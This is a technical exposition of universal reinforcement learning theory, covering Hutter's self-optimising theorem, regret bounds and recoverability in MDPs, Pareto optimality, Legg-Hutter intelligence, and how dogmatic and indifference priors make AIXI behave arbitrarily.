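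The proof starts from the fact that a policy's value in the Bayes mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest such average by definition, so it has the lowest weighted average regret:

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, R_m(\pi^\xi_m,\nu) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, R_m(\tilde\pi_m,\nu).$$

Regret is never negative, so the true environment's term on the left cannot exceed the whole sum. Dividing by $w(\mu)$ gives what Hutter calls the value difference relation:

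$$R_m(\pi^\xi_m,\mu) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)} \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, R_m(\tilde\pi_m,\nu).$$

The Bayes-optimal policy loses at most the rival's average loss over the class divided by the weight of the true environment. We still need to show that the rival's average loss per step goes to zero. This is immediate in a finite class. In an infinite class, we can set aside a tail of environments with total weight at most $\varepsilon$. The tail adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the average because no policy loses more than 1 per step, and the rival's loss per step eventually falls below $\varepsilon$ in each of the finitely many other environments.

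Suppose a rival loses at most $\sqrt{m}$ over $m$ steps in every environment. If the true environment has weight 1/2, the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most $2\sqrt{m}$, so its average loss per step is below 0.1 for any lifetime over 400 steps. If the weight is $2^{-20}$, the bound is about a million times $\sqrt{m}$ and guarantees the same average only for lifetimes over about 110 trillion steps. This bound grows in proportion to the inverse of the weight, whereas Solomonoff's bounds for prediction depend only on the weight's logarithm, so a weight of $2^{-20}$ counts as 20 bits.

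The loss can reach this bound, so the factor is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose again that there are two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives 1 in environment $\mu$, which has weight $w = 2^{-20}$, and 0 in the only other environment. A rival that tries B once at the start loses 0.5 in the other environment and nothing in $\mu$. The Bayes-optimal policy tries B only if the expected gain of $0.5\,w\,m$ exceeds the expected loss of $0.5\,(1-w)$, which requires a lifetime $m$ of more than 1,048,575 steps. At exactly that lifetime, always pressing A is still Bayes-optimal, and in $\mu$ it loses 524,287.5 units of reward, the most the bound allows. An agent with a longer lifetime tries B at its first step and loses nothing in $\mu$. As the lifetime grows, less probable environments become worth testing for, which is how the Bayes-optimal policy eventually matches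 its rivals.

The inequality can also give a rate at which the Bayes-optimal policy's average loss goes to zero. If one bound on the rival policy's regret holds for all environments in the class, the same bound holds for the Bayes-optimal policy up to the factor $1/w(\mu)$, whether the class is finite or countable. Often the rival's bound contains a constant that differs between environments. A finite class has a largest constant, so the Bayes-optimal policy still has the same rate. In an infinite class the constants may grow without limit, and then the theorem guarantees only that the average loss goes to zero, with no rate.

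### The classes that qualify

Hutter's main example is the class of finite MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. He calls these ergodic, although the usual definition requires every policy to do so. The two rooms with an open door meet Hutter's condition but not the usual one.

In these MDPs, a simple rival policy with a lifetime of $m$ steps can act at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimate all transition probabilities from what it has seen, and then follow the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were correct. The random phase takes up a fraction $m^{2/3}/m = m^{-1/3}$ of the lifetime. Estimates from $n$ steps are off by about $n^{-1/2}$, which is also $m^{-1/3}$ when $n = m^{2/3}$. With a lifetime of a million steps, the agent would explore for 10,000 steps, and both kinds of loss would be on the order of one per cent. The Bayes-optimal policy for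 a finite class of such MDPs therefore has an average regret that shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$.

The constants in front of this rate can be enormous, because random actions rarely reach distant states. With four actions to choose from and only one sequence of 19 actions that leads to the last of 20 states, a random attempt succeeds about once in 275 billion. Hutter did not try to find a better algorithm, since any algorithm that works is enough to prove the theorem. The restriction to countable classes is less serious. There are uncountably many MDPs, but those with rational transition probabilities are countable and come arbitrarily close to all the others.

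Several familiar problems are special cases of these MDPs, including classification tasks and bandits, in which the agent chooses repeatedly between levers with unknown payoffs. Sequence prediction qualifies as well, with Solomonoff's predictor as the rival. Hutter's list also includes

- environments in which the next percept depends on the last $k$ percepts rather than only on the latest one,
- factorisable environments, which break up into independent episodes,
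- certain partially observable MDPs, in which the agent sees only part of the state,
- repeated games.

In all these classes, early mistakes do not reduce what the agent can earn later. A class of repeated games may not qualify if it includes opponents that stop cooperating for good after one betrayal, because such an opponent is a trap.

### One agent instead of one for every lifetime

Hutter notes that the policy $\pi^\xi_m$ may differ for every $m$, so the theorem does not describe a single agent that improves as it ages. Discounting removes the fixed lifetime. The discounted version compares the Bayes-optimal policy with policies $\tilde\pi_1, \tilde\pi_2, \dots$, where $\tilde\pi_t$ takes over at step $t$ and its value from then on approaches the optimal value as $t$ grows. If such policies exist for every environment in the class, the value of the single Bayes-optimal policy also approaches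 the optimal value with probability 1.

The proof uses the same inequality but replaces the prior weight of $\mu$ with its posterior weight given the history so far. The bound is useful only if this posterior weight does not approach zero. With probability 1 it does not, because the expected value of its inverse never rises from one step to the next, and a non-negative quantity with that property converges to a finite limit.

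For MDPs, this version also needs an effective horizon that grows without limit. Hutter requires that $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t \to 1$, which holds for $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ but not for geometric discounting. The policy he compares against ignores everything that happened before step $t$, explores from scratch, and then exploits what it found. It loses little reward only if exploration takes up a small part of the horizon. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.5$, the next seven steps carry 99% of the weight, which is too few to explore 20 states.

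In the two-button example, a bounded horizon can keep the agent from ever exploring. Under geometric discounting, the Bayes-optimal policy tries button B only if $\mu$ has a weight of more than $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. A weight of $2^{-20}$ is below this threshold, and the agent's horizon is the same at step one billion as at step one, so it never tries B. Under $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, the agent first tries B at around step two million.

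Leike reports that the discounted theorem has caused great confusion because the version in Hutter's 2005 book is unclear about whose actions produce the histories. For the Bayes-optimal policy to succeed on its own history, the rivals must be able to take over on that history and do well. Most learning agents do well only on their own histories, where they have done the necessary exploring. If the histories come from such an agent, the theorem shows only that the Bayes-optimal policy would act well if it took over from that agent. Hutter's rival for MDPs avoids this problem because it ignores the past and can start from any state.

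### Why the theorem does not cover AIXI

AIXI's class contains both versions of Heaven and Hell, so no policy is self-optimising in it and the theorem's condition fails.

The theorem also does not show that AIXI is self-optimising when the true environment is a simple bandit, because the sum in the value difference relation runs over every environment in the mixture, not only those like the true one. Any rival loses at least $m/2$ in one of the two versions of Heaven and Hell, and both have fixed positive weights, so the right side of the relation grows in proportion to $m$ and gives no useful bound. As Leike notes, Hutter's result for MDPs is about an agent whose mixture contains only such MDPs. The agent's designer must already know that the world has no traps, and must leave every environment with a trap out of the prior.

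### Diameter and the price of learning

For MDPs with a known finite number of states, researchers have found much sharper bounds, and these depend on how hard it is to get around. The diameter $d$ is the longest expected travel time between two states under the best policy for the trip:

$$d = \max_{s \neq s'} \, \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\text{number of steps from } s \text{ to } s'\big].$$

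An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating. The two rooms with an open door have a diameter of 1. In Heaven and Hell, no policy leads from hell to heaven, so the diameter is infinite. Weakly communicating MDPs may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good, such as a start-up phase. Heaven and Hell is not weakly communicating either, because the agent stays forever in whichever place it enters.

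Auer and colleagues also proved a lower bound on regret to go with their upper bound of about $dS\sqrt{At}$. For every algorithm, there are MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $d$ in which its regret after $t$ steps is at least on the order of $\sqrt{dSAt}$. In the earlier example with 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the lower bound is about $28\sqrt{t}$ and the upper bound about $400\sqrt{t}$, so the average loss might fall to 0.1 per step after only 80,000 steps instead of 16 million.

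It took about ten years to close this gap. Part of the solution was to replace the diameter $d$ with the bias span $h$, the largest difference in total reward between two starting states if the agent acts optimally from both. With rewards between 0 and 1, $h$ is never larger than $d$, because an agent in the worse state can travel to the better one in about $d$ steps and loses at most 1 per step on the way. It can be far smaller. For example, a corridor of 1,000 rooms that all offer the same reward has a diameter of 999 and a bias span of 0.

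In 2019 Zhang and Ji reached the best possible rate, $\sqrt{hSAt}$, but their algorithm must know $h$ in advance and is computationally intractable. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave a tractable algorithm that doesn't need to know $h$. However, its guarantee reaches the optimal rate only after an astronomical number of steps, even for small MDPs. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, drastically reduced this number. The table gives it for 20 states, 4 actions and $d = h = 10$, again without constants and logarithms.

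| Algorithm | Regret after $t$ steps | Must know $h$? | Steps until the optimal rate holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and colleagues | $dS\sqrt{At}$ | No | Never |
| Zhang and Ji | $\sqrt{hSAt}$ | Yes | About $10^{20}$ |
| Boone and Zhang | $\sqrt{hSAt}$ | No | About $10^{74}$ |
| Zamir and colleagues, $h$ unknown | $\sqrt{hSAt}$ | No | 3.2 million |
| Zamir and colleagues, $h$ known | $\sqrt{hSAt}$ | Yes | 320,000 |

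The algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, like most in this line of work, relies on optimism. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and plans with the resulting estimates. It gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so they look better than they would from the data alone. The agent either finds that such an action is good or collects data that shrink the bonus. It replans whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles.

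The difference between the last two rows of the table is partly unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues proved that no algorithm can bring the extra regret from the early phase below the order of $h^2SA$ in all MDPs without knowing $h$, while an algorithm that knows $h$ can reduce it to the order of $hS^2A$. If the transitions are deterministic and $h$ is known, the total regret hardly grows with time. In the example, it would stay at about 800 units, ignoring constants and logarithms.

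All these rates are for the worst MDP of a given size, and which MDP is worst changes with $t$. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, instead fixes one MDP and lets $t$ grow. His algorithm has regret $K \log t$ plus terms that grow more slowly, in every communicating MDP. The constant $K$ is the smallest possible for any algorithm that does reasonably well in all of them. It measures the least regret needed to rule out every "confusing" alternative, meaning an MDP that has different optimal policies but looks the same as the true MDP to an agent acting optimally in the true one.

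This does not contradict the lower bound of $\sqrt{dSAt}$. After a million steps, $\log t$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{t}$ is 1,000, but $K$ can be very large when two policies are almost equally good, as they are in the worst-case MDPs. $K$ is also discontinuous, so a tiny change in the MDP can change it greatly, and the algorithm needs a special procedure to estimate it from data.

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) settles the related question of how good a policy an algorithm can find from $n$ samples when reward lost during learning does not count. The error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, and the best bound again depends on the bias span. The method that achieves this bound requires the span in advance. The alternative method does not, but its bound is in terms of the diameter.

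### Recoverability

None of these bounds applies directly to a universal agent, whose environment may have no states that ever recur. But Zamir and colleagues derive theirs through an inequality whose idea carries over. They first bound a more lenient kind of regret, which compares the agent at each step with the best it could do from its *present* state under discounting. This kind of regret can be sublinear even where there are traps. They then show that in a weakly communicating MDP, ordinary regret exceeds the lenient kind by at most

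$$(1-\gamma)\cdot \text{span}(V^*_\gamma)\cdot t,$$

where $\text{span}(V^*_\gamma)$ is the largest difference in optimal discounted reward between two states, without scaling. It never exceeds $2h$, so with $\gamma = 1 - 1/t$ the whole term is at most $2h$. In Heaven and Hell the span would be $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the term would be $t$, the entire available reward. An agent that acts well from wherever it finds itself therefore has low regret, provided that where it finds itself does not matter much.

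Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, had expressed this proviso without any reference to states. An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\; \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi^*_\nu}\big[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\big[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\big] \Big| \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Both terms are the expected value of acting optimally from step $t$ on. In the first, the agent has until then followed $\pi^*_\nu$, the policy with the highest discounted value. In the second, it has followed some other policy $\pi$. The condition requires the difference between the terms to tend to zero as $t$ grows, even for the worst $\pi$. In Heaven and Hell, the difference stays at 1. Strict ergodicity is a stronger condition, because it requires that the agent get back whatever it does, not only if it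 acts optimally.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function as well as the environment. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step in a lit room and 0 in a dark one, and needs one step to cross from the dark room to the lit one. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the optimal value is 0.5 in the dark room and 1 in the lit room, and this gap doesn't shrink over time. So even this harmless environment is not recoverable under geometric discounting. Leike and colleagues note that recovery would have to become faster and faster to make up for a horizon that doesn't grow. If the horizon grows without limit, one lost step matters less and less, and every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent sees only part of the state. Bandits are recoverable under any discount function, because the rewards from each lever don't depend on the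 agent's past actions.

Recoverability is still a strong assumption. It fails, for example, if a robot can damage its arm beyond repair. Bounding lost reward in such environments requires other help, such as advice from a mentor.

### From acting well in the end to sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues proved that, in a recoverable environment, a guarantee about the agent's present situation implies one about its whole life. Suppose that $\mu$ is recoverable, the policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean in $\mu$, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Then regret is sublinear, meaning that $R_m(\pi,\mu)/m \to 0$. Thompson sampling repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current posterior weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. It is asymptotically optimal in mean, so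 under the same discount conditions it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class.

The proof compares $\pi$ with $\pi_m$, the policy that collects the most total reward in $m$ steps.

1. By recoverability, the expected optimal value at a late step $t$ is almost the same whether the agent has followed $\pi$ or $\pi_m$ until then.
2. By asymptotic optimality, the expected value of $\pi$ itself is close to that optimal value, while the value of $\pi_m$ cannot exceed the optimal value on its own history. From some step $t_0$ on, the discounted reward of $\pi_m$ therefore exceeds that of $\pi$ by less than $\varepsilon$. This holds for all $m$ at once.
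3. Regret counts undiscounted reward, so the last step is to convert. Imagine a discounted window that starts at each step from $t_0$ to $m$, and weight these windows so that together they count each of those steps exactly once. In every window $\pi$ falls behind by less than $\varepsilon$ on average. The only other error comes from the parts of the windows that extend beyond $m$, and these add up to about one effective horizon.

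For the average loss per step, this gives

$$\frac{R_m(\pi,\mu)}{m} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{t_0}{m} + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}.$$

As $m$ grows, the last two terms go to zero. Only $\varepsilon$ remains, and it can be as small as we like.

The discount function's horizon should grow, because otherwise few environments are recoverable, but it must grow more slowly than time. The weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ meet both conditions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their horizon is about 940 steps at age 10,000, or 9% of the agent's age, and about 9,200 steps at age one million, or less than 1%. If $t_0$ were 10,000, the regret after a million steps would be at most about 29,400, or 0.03 per step. In general nobody knows $t_0$, so the theorem gives no rate. Hutter's example of $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ fails the second condition because its horizon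 grows in proportion to time. An agent with such a horizon might repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life so far on exploring.

The other two conditions rule out steps that the agent has little reason to care about. If some discount weights were zero, the agent could waste the reward at those steps without losing any value. If the weights swung between high and low, it could waste reward at the low-weight steps and lose little value.

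The converse of the theorem is false. In a bandit where one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, a policy that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps. Under geometric discounting, however, its value falls short of the optimum by at least $1-\gamma$ at each mistake, so it is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret. Suppose that its first action settles everything. One action pays 1 now and 0.5 at every later step, and the other pays 0 now and 0.6 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are

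$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 = 0.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6 = 0.3,$$

so the agent takes the first action. Over $m$ steps it collects $1 + 0.5\,(m-1)$, while the other action would have brought $0.6\,(m-1)$. From the twelfth step on the agent has positive regret,

$$R_m = 0.1\,(m-1) - 1,$$

which comes to 98.9 after 1,000 steps and keeps growing by 0.1 per step. The agent has nothing to learn, and its policy is asymptotically optimal because it is optimal at every step by the discounted standard. The loss arises because the agent maximises discounted reward and regret counts undiscounted reward.

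The definition of recoverability excludes this environment because it uses the *absolute* difference between the two expected values. Here the "wrong" first action leaves the agent with 0.6 per step instead of 0.5, so the difference stays at 0.1. A more patient agent, with a discount factor above about 0.91, would take the second action. But the same problem arises with other rewards. If the second action pays 0.505 per step instead of 0.6, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ still takes the first action and then loses 0.005 per step forever.

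## What does Bayes-optimality guarantee, and how much depends on the prior?

The self-optimising theorem does not cover AIXI, but Hutter's 2002 paper proving it also contains two results that hold for every class of environments, with or without traps.

### Pareto optimality

The first result is that the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^\xi$ is always Pareto optimal, and the proof is short. Suppose some policy $\pi'$ did at least as well as $\pi^\xi$ in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Value in the Bayes mixture is a weighted average over the class, and every weight is positive, so

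$$V_\xi^{\pi'} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^{\pi'} \;>\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^{\pi^\xi} = V_\xi^{\pi^\xi}.$$

But $\pi^\xi$ has the highest value in the mixture by definition, so $\pi'$ cannot exist.

In a small class, Pareto optimality excludes some bad policies. In the two-button example, A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B always gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. A policy that starts with B and keeps pressing it forever after getting 0 is not Pareto optimal, because switching to A after the first 0 does better in one environment and equally well in the other. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent and looked for stronger ones.

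Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments, as AIXI's does. For example, the sensible policy does not dominate the stubborn one in this larger class, because the stubborn policy gets more reward in at least one environment. In that environment, the first press of B gives a reward of 0, and then the agent gets 1 forever if it presses B again and 0 forever if it does not.

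The general proof builds such an environment for any policy $\pi$ and any rival $\pi'$. For deterministic policies it goes as follows.

1. If $\pi'$ does better than $\pi$ in some environment, then the two policies must at some point choose different actions after the same history. Let $h$ be such a history, and let $k$ be the step at which they part.
2. Define an environment $\mu$ that produces the percepts in $h$ during the first $k-1$ steps, whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes the action $\pi(h)$, it gets reward 1 forever. If it takes any other action, it gets reward 0 forever.
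3. Both policies collect the same rewards before step $k$. From then on $\pi$ gets everything and $\pi'$ gets nothing, so
$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\pi'} = \Gamma_k/\Gamma_1 > 0.$$
4. The rival therefore does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$, and cannot show that $\pi$ fails to be Pareto optimal.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Each one is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action. Each environment also needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is trivial in much smaller classes too.

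If the discount factor is 0.5 and the first difference is at step 11, the advantage of $\pi$ in its buddy environment is about 0.001. This is enough for Pareto optimality because the definition doesn't depend on the size of an advantage or the probability of the environment where it occurs. Both AIXI and an agent that repeats one action forever are Pareto optimal in this class.

### Balanced Pareto optimality and intelligence

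Hutter's other result does take sizes and probabilities into account. Let $\Delta_\nu = V_\nu^{\pi^\xi} - V_\nu^{\pi'}$ be the advantage of the Bayes-optimal policy over a rival in environment $\nu$. Then

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu = V_\xi^{\pi^\xi} - V_\xi^{\pi'} \ge 0.$$

If a rival policy earns more reward than the Bayes-optimal policy in some environments, it loses at least as much in others, once we multiply each gain and loss by the environment's prior weight. Hutter calls this balanced Pareto optimality.

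The weights determine how much value a rival policy can gain in one environment by giving up value in another. Suppose the rival's value differs from the Bayes-optimal policy's in only two environments, one with a complexity of 10 bits and the other 20 bits. With $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, the simpler environment has 1,024 times the weight. A rival that gives up 0.0005 of value in the simpler environment can gain at most 0.512 in the more complex one, while a rival that gives up 0.5 in the more complex environment can gain at most 0.0005 in the simpler one. The guarantee therefore protects the agent's value in simple environments but allows large losses in complex ones. Which environments count as simple depends on the universal computer that defines $K$.

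Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made this weighted average into a definition. Informally, they describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally, an agent's intelligence is its value averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior as weights:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi.$$

Legg and Hutter's version avoids discounting by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many environments, so the weights cannot all be equal. They use Occam's razor, which intelligence tests also rely on, to justify giving simpler environments more weight. For example, a person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

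One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will show heads and gets reward 1 for each correct guess. Suppose the class has only three environments: fair coins with weight 1/2, coins that always land heads with weight 1/4, and coins that always land tails with weight 1/4. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time with the fair coins and never with the others, so it scores 0.25. A patient agent that learns which coins it has comes close to $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$. If we change the weights to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first agent scores 0.49 and no agent can score more than 0.51, so learning adds at most 0.02 even though the agents and environments are the same.

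AIXI has the highest possible intelligence by definition if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. On this basis, *From AGI to ASI* treats machine intelligence as a continuum that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence and ends at AIXI. Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because one computable environment always gives reward 1, another always gives 0, and both have positive weight. A version of AIXI that minimises expected reward has the lowest score.

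*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure depends on the choice of universal computer and gives nearly all the weight to simple environments. The paper estimates that performance in environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determines the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The dependence on the universal computer is the more serious problem. Some concentration of weight is unavoidable, because the weights have a finite sum and so a finite number of environments must carry almost all of it.

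### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed that a universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad. Let $\pi$ be a computable policy, for example one that takes the same action at every step, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to hell and gets reward 0 from that step on. Now choose a small threshold $\varepsilon$ and form a new mixture,

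$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in $\xi$ keeps a positive weight. The weights sum to less than 1, which the theory allows because only their ratios matter. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology $\pi$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are 0.5 for $\nu$ and 0.005 for $\xi$, so the odds are 100 to 1 that deviating leads to hell.

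1. *Before any deviation.* As long as the agent has followed $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ have given the same probability to everything it has seen. No observation favours one over the other, so the odds are still 100 to 1. As probabilities, these are 0.9901 and 0.0099.
2. *The value of deviating.* With probability 0.9901 the agent goes to hell and gets 0. With probability 0.0099 it does not, and its value is then at most 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.0099.
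3. *The value of following $\pi$.* Here $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree, so the value is $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, the value that the ordinary mixture gives to $\pi$ after the history $h$ so far.
4. *The choice.* If $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ is more than 0.01, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action.

After the next percept, the agent is in the same position as before. It could get evidence against hell only by deviating from $\pi$, so it never gets any. It gives up $\pi$ only if it comes to expect almost no reward from it. For this reason, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour.

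Leike and Hutter apply this to sequence prediction, the task for which Solomonoff's theory works best. Suppose that an agent gets reward 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and that every bit is 1. Let $\pi$ be the policy that guesses 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half right. AIXI can soon tell from its rewards that every bit has been 1, but it still guesses 0 two times out of three because it expects to go to hell if it deviates from $\pi$.

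The result depends on how patient the agent is. With a discount factor of 0.5, the value of $\pi$ is lowest just after a correct guess, when the next two will be wrong, and that minimum is $1/7$. (The mixture's estimate may be lower in the first few steps, before a pattern emerges, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ compensates for this.) With a discount factor of 0.1, the minimum is only 0.0090. An agent that has worked out the sequence can get nearly 0.0099 by deviating, so it guesses 1, receives its reward, and discovers that there is no hell. This agrees with Hutter's error bound for a version of AIXI that looks only one step ahead, which has nothing to lose by deviating when $\pi$ is about to guess wrong.

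The same construction works in other tasks. AIXI can get stuck on any lever with a positive expected reward in a bandit, or in any loop that brings some reward in an MDP. An agent whose mixture contains only ergodic MDPs avoids this problem if its effective horizon grows without limit, because the self-optimising theorem applies to that class whatever the weights are.

### Clever and stupid AIXIs

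The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow $\pi$ only while $\pi$'s value in the mixture stays above $\varepsilon$, but with discounting this can last long enough to fix almost all of the agent's value. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first seven steps carry more than 99% of the weight. There are finitely many histories of up to seven steps, and $\pi$ has positive value in the mixture after each of them, so we can choose $\varepsilon$ below all these values. AIXI then follows $\pi$ for the first seven steps whatever happens, even if every reward is zero, so its value differs from that of $\pi$ by less than 0.01 in every environment.

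If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy can be written as a finite table of actions, so every policy is computable. Leike and Hutter conclude that for each policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows exactly that policy until the end of its life.

Three consequences for Legg-Hutter intelligence follow.

- *Some AIXIs are stupid.* Fix the intelligence measure, and take a policy whose score is close to the minimum. A table of its first $k$ actions is enough to reproduce its score almost exactly. With the dogmatic prior for this table, AIXI scores close to the minimum too.
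- *Any given AIXI is stupid by some measure.* Fix the agent, look at its first action, and put nearly all the weight of the measure on a version of Heaven and Hell in which this action leads to hell. With a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.
- *Any computable policy is intelligent by some measure.* If the measure uses the dogmatic prior for a policy, that policy scores almost as high as possible. This applies even to the policy of doing nothing.

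Another construction, the indifference prior, leaves the agent with no preference between actions. In the simplest case, the agent lives for one step and has two buttons. If every environment in the mixture is paired with an equally weighted copy in which the buttons are swapped, the agent expects the same reward from either button. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter define a universal computer that reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a list of swaps, one bit per step, and runs the rest on an ordinary universal computer. All lists have the same weight, so what the agent learns about the buttons at one step gives it no information about them at the next. Each percept therefore has the same probability whatever the agent does. Every policy is then Bayes-optimal and has the highest possible intelligence score, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

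### Why a bad machine does little harm to a predictor

In Solomonoff's theory, changing the universal machine changes the bound on prediction errors by at most a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

The constant can be small even when a predictor has a dogmatic prior. Suppose its mixture gives a weight of 0.5 to some absurd hypothesis about the sequence and only 0.005 to the ordinary mixture, as in $\xi'$. For a deterministic sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, the halving argument limits a predictor that uses the ordinary mixture to 20 errors. The absurd hypothesis makes the true program's share of the weight 101 times smaller, which allows six more halvings and raises the limit to 26 errors. An agent with the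 same two weights, however, can lose two thirds of its reward for the rest of its life.

The predictor tests the absurd hypothesis at every step, whatever it guesses, but the agent could test the threat of hell only by deviating, which its prior makes look too risky. For this reason, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the theorem that the choice of machine makes at most a constant difference.

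The guarantee for prediction is also limited. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the error bound on a given sequence is always finite, but a poor choice of machine can make it arbitrarily large. The indifference prior uses a machine on which every program is longer than $m$ bits, so the bound allows a predictor to be wrong at all of the first $m$ steps.

### The search for a natural machine

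Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind these priors are unnatural. An agent built on a natural universal machine might not expect such strange dangers, but it is hard to define "natural".

Hutter had suggested requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on some ordinary reference machine $U$. A compiler is a program that makes one machine behave like another, and its length measures how different the two are. One could also require a short compiler in the opposite direction. The table gives Leike and Hutter's upper bounds on both lengths for their two constructions, omitting additive constants.

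| Prior | Bits needed to run the bad machine on $U$ | Bits needed to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior for policy $\pi$ and threshold $\varepsilon$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference prior is easy to describe on $U$, because "a million" has a short description. But running $U$ on the bad machine takes a million extra bits, so requiring short compilers in both directions excludes this prior. That requirement still allows the dogmatic prior, because if $\pi$ always takes the same action and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the compiler for $U$ on the bad machine needs only 7 bits, and the compiler in the other direction is also short.

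Limiting compiler length restricts how bad a policy the agent can get stuck with. With a 7-bit limit, it can get stuck with any simple policy worth more than about 0.01, and with a 20-bit limit, any worth more than about a millionth. Even under the 7-bit limit, an agent can still fail by getting stuck at 0.02 when it could have nearly 1. Leike and Hutter also observe that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of $U$.

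In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. He starts from a string $s$ of a million random bits and two machines. The first is an ordinary universal machine, on which $s$ has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The second prints $s$ if its program is the single bit 0, and if the program starts with 1, it runs the rest on the first machine. The second machine is also universal, but it gives $s$ a probability of at least 1/2. It can simulate the first with one extra bit, while the first needs the whole of $s$ to simulate the second.

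To turn this into a measure, he considered a random walk over all universal machines. After reading one bit of its program, a machine behaves like some other machine, which may also be universal, so feeding in random bits leads from machine to machine. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, that frequency could measure the machine's naturalness, and the average over all machines would be a prior that doesn't depend on any particular one.

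Müller showed that no such frequencies exist by constructing an endless chain of machines in which each simulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. The walk can enter this chain, which he compares to a computer virus, and never leave.

Müller also found a more general obstacle. If the same computable rule renames the strings that every machine prints, the machines simulate each other exactly as before, so a string and its new name must have the same probability. Each string has infinitely many possible names, and infinitely many strings can have equal probabilities only if those probabilities are all zero. A smaller set of machines can have stable frequencies, but the renamed set then has them too, and there is no reason to prefer either set. Müller concludes that all attempts to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

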